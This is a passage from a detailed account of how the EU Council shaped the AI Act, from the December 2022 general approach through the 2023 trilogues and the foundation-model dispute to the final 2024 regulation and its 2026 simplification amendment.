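Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Council had "adopted" its general approach that day. This was imprecise, because only ministers can adopt a general approach. The presidency had asked the committee to approve the text and recommend that ministers reach a general approach on 6 December. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) of the meeting says only that the committee "prepared this item for the Council meeting".

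The mistake is understandable, since some negotiating mandates do come from Coreper. The same summary record shows that Coreper II gave the presidency one that week, for a law against economic coercion by other countries. For the AI Act, the presidency chose to seek a general approach from ministers. The ministers were unlikely to change a text that all 27 governments supported, but they could still do so when they met on 6 December.

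## The ministers' decision of 6 December 2022 and how the mandate was used

The telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on 6 December 2022. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, chaired the meeting. Coreper I had sent the ministers the final compromise text and invited them to confirm it as a general approach. They did so unanimously and without changes, according to the Council of the EU's draft minutes, *Ontwerpnotulen Raad van de Europese Unie (Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie)* (2023).

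The AI Act was one of four draft laws on the agenda. Bartoš said the text struck a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. According to the Council of the EU's public summary, ministers thought the act could set a global standard as the first law of its kind. Adriaansens and van Huffelen (2022) gave the Dutch parliament a fuller account in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*. All the governments said they were satisfied, but some listed points for the presidency to watch in the talks with the European Parliament, including the definition of AI, the limits of the high-risk category (particularly for insurance) and the burden on small companies. Thierry Breton, the responsible Commissioner, said a stable legal framework would help attract investment.

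A qualified majority would have been enough to adopt the text, but a government that voted against it risked losing influence over the next stage. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digital affairs, had made this argument six days earlier about the digital identity law, which was also up for a general approach. She said the Netherlands would put itself outside the negotiations if it were the only country to oppose that law. The same reasoning probably applied to the AI Act, since several governments supported it despite their objections.

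### What governments put on record

Germany's objections are the hardest to identify. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the country supported the text, asked for "improvements on certain aspects" and referred to written comments of 8 November without describing their content. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022) that the exemptions for security agencies broke the German government's own promises on fundamental rights.

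Austria supported the text "in a spirit of compromise" but wanted a general ban on real-time remote biometric identification, covering companies as well as police, with narrow exceptions in the public interest. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in most cases, whereas the Council's text mainly required users of these systems to tell people about them.

Several of Austria's objections concerned regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Under the text, data protection authorities had to use their powers flexibly in sandboxes to support innovation, and participants could escape fines. Austria argued that this conflicted with the GDPR, which guarantees those authorities' independence. It also objected that companies could reuse personal data in a sandbox with no fixed limit on how long they kept it. Because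 Austria was claiming that parts of the text were unlawful, these objections were harder to dismiss than a preference for stricter rules.

The Netherlands had obtained more of what it wanted. Its government said its requests had led to several additions, including the right to complain to an authority and the duty of public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems (Adriaansens, 2022, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). It had also asked for a duty to tell people when a high-risk system was used on them, but too few other governments supported this.

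Members of the Dutch parliament pressed the government on both registration and notification in a debate on 30 November, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022). A motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz, Leijten and Ceder asked for public registration of all high-risk systems used by government, including the police. Adriaansens replied that criminals could exploit information about a system built for a particular investigation. The government had therefore argued for a temporary exception, under which the system would be registered once the investigation was over. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that predictive policing affects whole neighbourhoods, whose residents may want to know why the police are there. The minister's argument does not really address predictive policing, which is not tied to a single investigation after which the secrecy would end.

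Leijten also wanted anyone affected by an AI decision to receive an understandable explanation, including the data used. Van Huffelen agreed with the aim but said it was too late to change the Council's position. She promised to raise the issue with the ministers and again during the trilogues, and suggested that Dutch members contact their colleagues in the European Parliament. Leijten asked whether the Netherlands could at least attach a statement to show that the Council was divided. Van Huffelen promised to consider what form this could take, but the minutes contain statements on the AI Act only from Germany and Austria.

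The final Act gave the Dutch members much of what they had asked for. For most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, organisations must tell people when they use one to make or support decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. Police must register many of their systems, but in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

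### Objections from business and consumer groups

The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's definition of AI but thought the high-risk category was too wide, especially where product safety law already applied. It also worried that companies would delay investment until the Commission clarified the exemption for "purely accessory" outputs. The text gave the Commission a year to do this and included some examples in the meantime. A Dutch consultation of small businesses in September 2022 suggests the worry was reasonable. Participants had so many questions about how the law worked that they never reached the ones prepared for the meeting, and the organisers concluded that the main burden for small companies would be finding out which rules applied to them.

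BusinessEurope also argued that regulating general-purpose AI contradicted an approach based on the risks of particular uses, and might cut Europe off from useful systems. It asked for an impact assessment with full consultation, though the Council's text already required both before the Commission could adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. The request was somewhat at odds with BusinessEurope's complaints elsewhere about uncertainty, which further study would prolong.

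Outside groups were far apart on insurance. Insurance Europe's *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) complained that the Council had added the industry to the list without a proper impact assessment. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted wider coverage, and one of its examples was a woman who pays more for car insurance because she lives in a poor neighbourhood. The Council listed only life and health insurance, so its text would not have made the car insurer's system high-risk.

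The Council had already met some demands in BEUC's *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection* (2022) that were aimed at the Commission's proposal. Its text banned social scoring by companies, let people complain to an authority and created a pool of experts to assist national regulators. It did not ban emotion recognition, let the Commission step in when a national authority failed to act, or let consumer groups seek collective redress. Austria had also asked for collective redress, which the final Act added by bringing infringements under the EU's law on representative actions. After the ministers' meeting, BEUC called their position "disappointing" for consumers.

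### How the presidency used the mandate

In trilogues, negotiators usually work from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the possible compromise. Officials settle the easier points in technical meetings and leave the rest to the politicians. Before the presidency asks Coreper for a revised mandate, it finds out what governments could accept. It also reports to them after each round, so they can object before the whole text is settled.

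Sweden took over the presidency in January 2023 but had to wait for the Parliament to adopt its position, which it did on 14 June. The first trilogue took place that evening, and Spain took over the presidency two weeks later. By then the Council's text had begun to look dated. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met in December. The Parliament had since written detailed duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built, while the Council still had only its plan for a later implementing act.

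Spain began by asking the working party where it could move. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, delegations were to discuss three disputes on 5 July, before the trilogue on 18 July:

- On the definition of AI, the options included moving towards the Parliament, keeping the Council's wording, or waiting for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition the Parliament had used.
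- The Parliament wanted an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, which the Council's text did not require. Spain suggested moving towards this but dropping the six-week consultation that the Parliament wanted beforehand.
- On high-risk classification, governments could keep their own test, accept the Parliament's, or look for common ground in binding criteria that companies would apply themselves.

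The final Act largely follows the third option on the definition and classification, and Spain's suggested compromise on fundamental rights. It requires the assessment mostly from public bodies and from companies that provide public services, score people's credit, or price life and health insurance. It leaves out the six-week consultation. The July meeting did not settle any of this, but the presidency was already identifying possible concessions months before it had to make them.

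### The dispute over foundation models

In November 2023 the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that month, the three governments proposed that developers commit to codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. They feared that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. A few days later, industry associations objected that rules for general-purpose systems and foundation models would regulate a technology, although the Act was supposed to regulate risky uses.

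All three governments had supported the general approach, which accepted that developers of general-purpose systems should have binding duties. They were now asking for less than the Council's mandate, while Spain had to negotiate with a Parliament that would not accept a law leaving these systems to self-regulation. Spain could not ignore the three, which were among the largest member states and needed only one more country to block the final text.

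According to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), the compromise was a tiered system first proposed by the Commission. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and those whose models could pose "systemic" risks would have more. The Act presumes such risks if training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Codes of practice would help companies comply, which kept part of the three governments' idea but tied it to legal duties.

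The police provisions were also disputed until the end. A week before the last trilogue, Amnesty International urged governments in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) to effectively regulate the use of AI by police, migration and national security authorities. The Council resisted the Parliament's full ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, and the deal kept exceptions for police. The Parliament won bans on emotion recognition at work and on some forms of predictive policing.

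The negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Officials then had to turn the political deal into a complete legal text, and Belgium took over the presidency in January. France and Germany had doubts about the result until shortly before the vote in Coreper I, which approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024. The Parliament adopted the text on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it unanimously on 21 May, at a meeting of the telecommunications ministers, and it entered into force on 1 August as Regulation 2024/1689.

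### What remained of the 2022 position

| Subject | General approach, 2022 | Regulation 2024/1689 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Autonomy, and inference by one or both of two named approaches | Autonomy and inference, with no approaches named in the definition | Changed, but the core survived |
| Exemption from high-risk status | Output "purely accessory" to a decision | Four listed conditions, with no exemption for profiling | Idea survived, test replaced |
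| National security | Excluded even if a system also has other purposes | Excluded where and in so far as the purpose is exclusively national security, defence or military | Mostly survived |
| General-purpose AI | Duties to follow in an implementing act | Duties in the Act itself | Replaced |
| Central enforcement | National authorities, with EU support | National authorities for most systems, the Commission for general-purpose models | Partly replaced |

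The definition changed less in substance than in wording. The two named approaches moved to the recitals, which still exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The main change for governments was that they lost their vote on how to interpret the definition, because the Commission would explain it through non-binding guidelines instead of an implementing act.

The final exemption can free a listed system from the high-risk requirements if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The two recruitment tools described earlier would probably be treated as they were under the Council's text. The tool that translates applications does preparatory work, while the one that scores applicants does profiling, which is always high-risk. The new conditions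 are more specific, but companies still have to judge whether they meet them. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Gibson Dunn expected authorities to be able to fine companies that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The final Act restored the word "exclusively" to the national security exemption, after the Czech presidency had removed it. Governments still kept the protection that mattered most to them, because the Act treats each purpose separately. An intelligence service's own use of a system stays outside the Act even if the police use the same system.

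The Council gave up much more on general-purpose AI. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can no longer avoid their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, and governments do not have the "final say" that the implementing act was meant to give them. Even so, BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) criticised the rules for not requiring independent third-party audits of the models.

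This change also introduced the central enforcement that governments had avoided in 2022. The Commission alone supervises the duties on general-purpose models, through a new AI Office, and can fine their providers. National authorities kept most other enforcement. The AI Board kept the form the Council had wanted.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider programme to simplify EU law. This time the Council's examination was led by the Antici Group on Simplification, which handles simplification proposals across many policy fields, instead of the telecommunications working party. The proposal then went to Coreper under the Cypriot presidency.

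Telecommunications officials still had an interest in the file. A Council of the EU note of 13 May 2026 carries the code TELECOM, listed after the codes for simplification and the Antici group. These codes show which policy fields a document concerns but do not establish who negotiated it. The telecommunications working party kept other parts of the Commission's digital package, including the proposal on business wallets. Telecommunications ministers could influence the AI amendment through their governments' positions, but the amendment did not go from their working party to a general approach, the route they had used in 2022.

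Time was short because most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Talks in April failed after about 12 hours, when some governments and members of the Parliament insisted on leaving out industries that already had their own safety rules. The negotiators reached a deal in a session that began on 6 May. Coreper confirmed it a week later and authorised the presidency to send the Parliament the usual letter promising that the Council will accept the text if the Parliament adopts it unchanged.

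According to VOV World's *EU countries reach preliminary agreement on eased AI regulations*, the deal postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and law enforcement to 2 December 2027 and exempted machinery from the Act. High-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from high-risk status, but the Council and the Parliament both restored it in their positions. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* acknowledged this while criticising most of the other changes. The duty had not been in the Council's 2022 text and had come out of the trilogues.

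The Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, as BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported. By then, ministers in any Council formation could adopt the text without discussion. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its new ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December.

The argument about sectoral rules extended beyond machinery. On 15 July, BEUC and groups representing doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others asked EU policymakers to keep medical devices within the Act.
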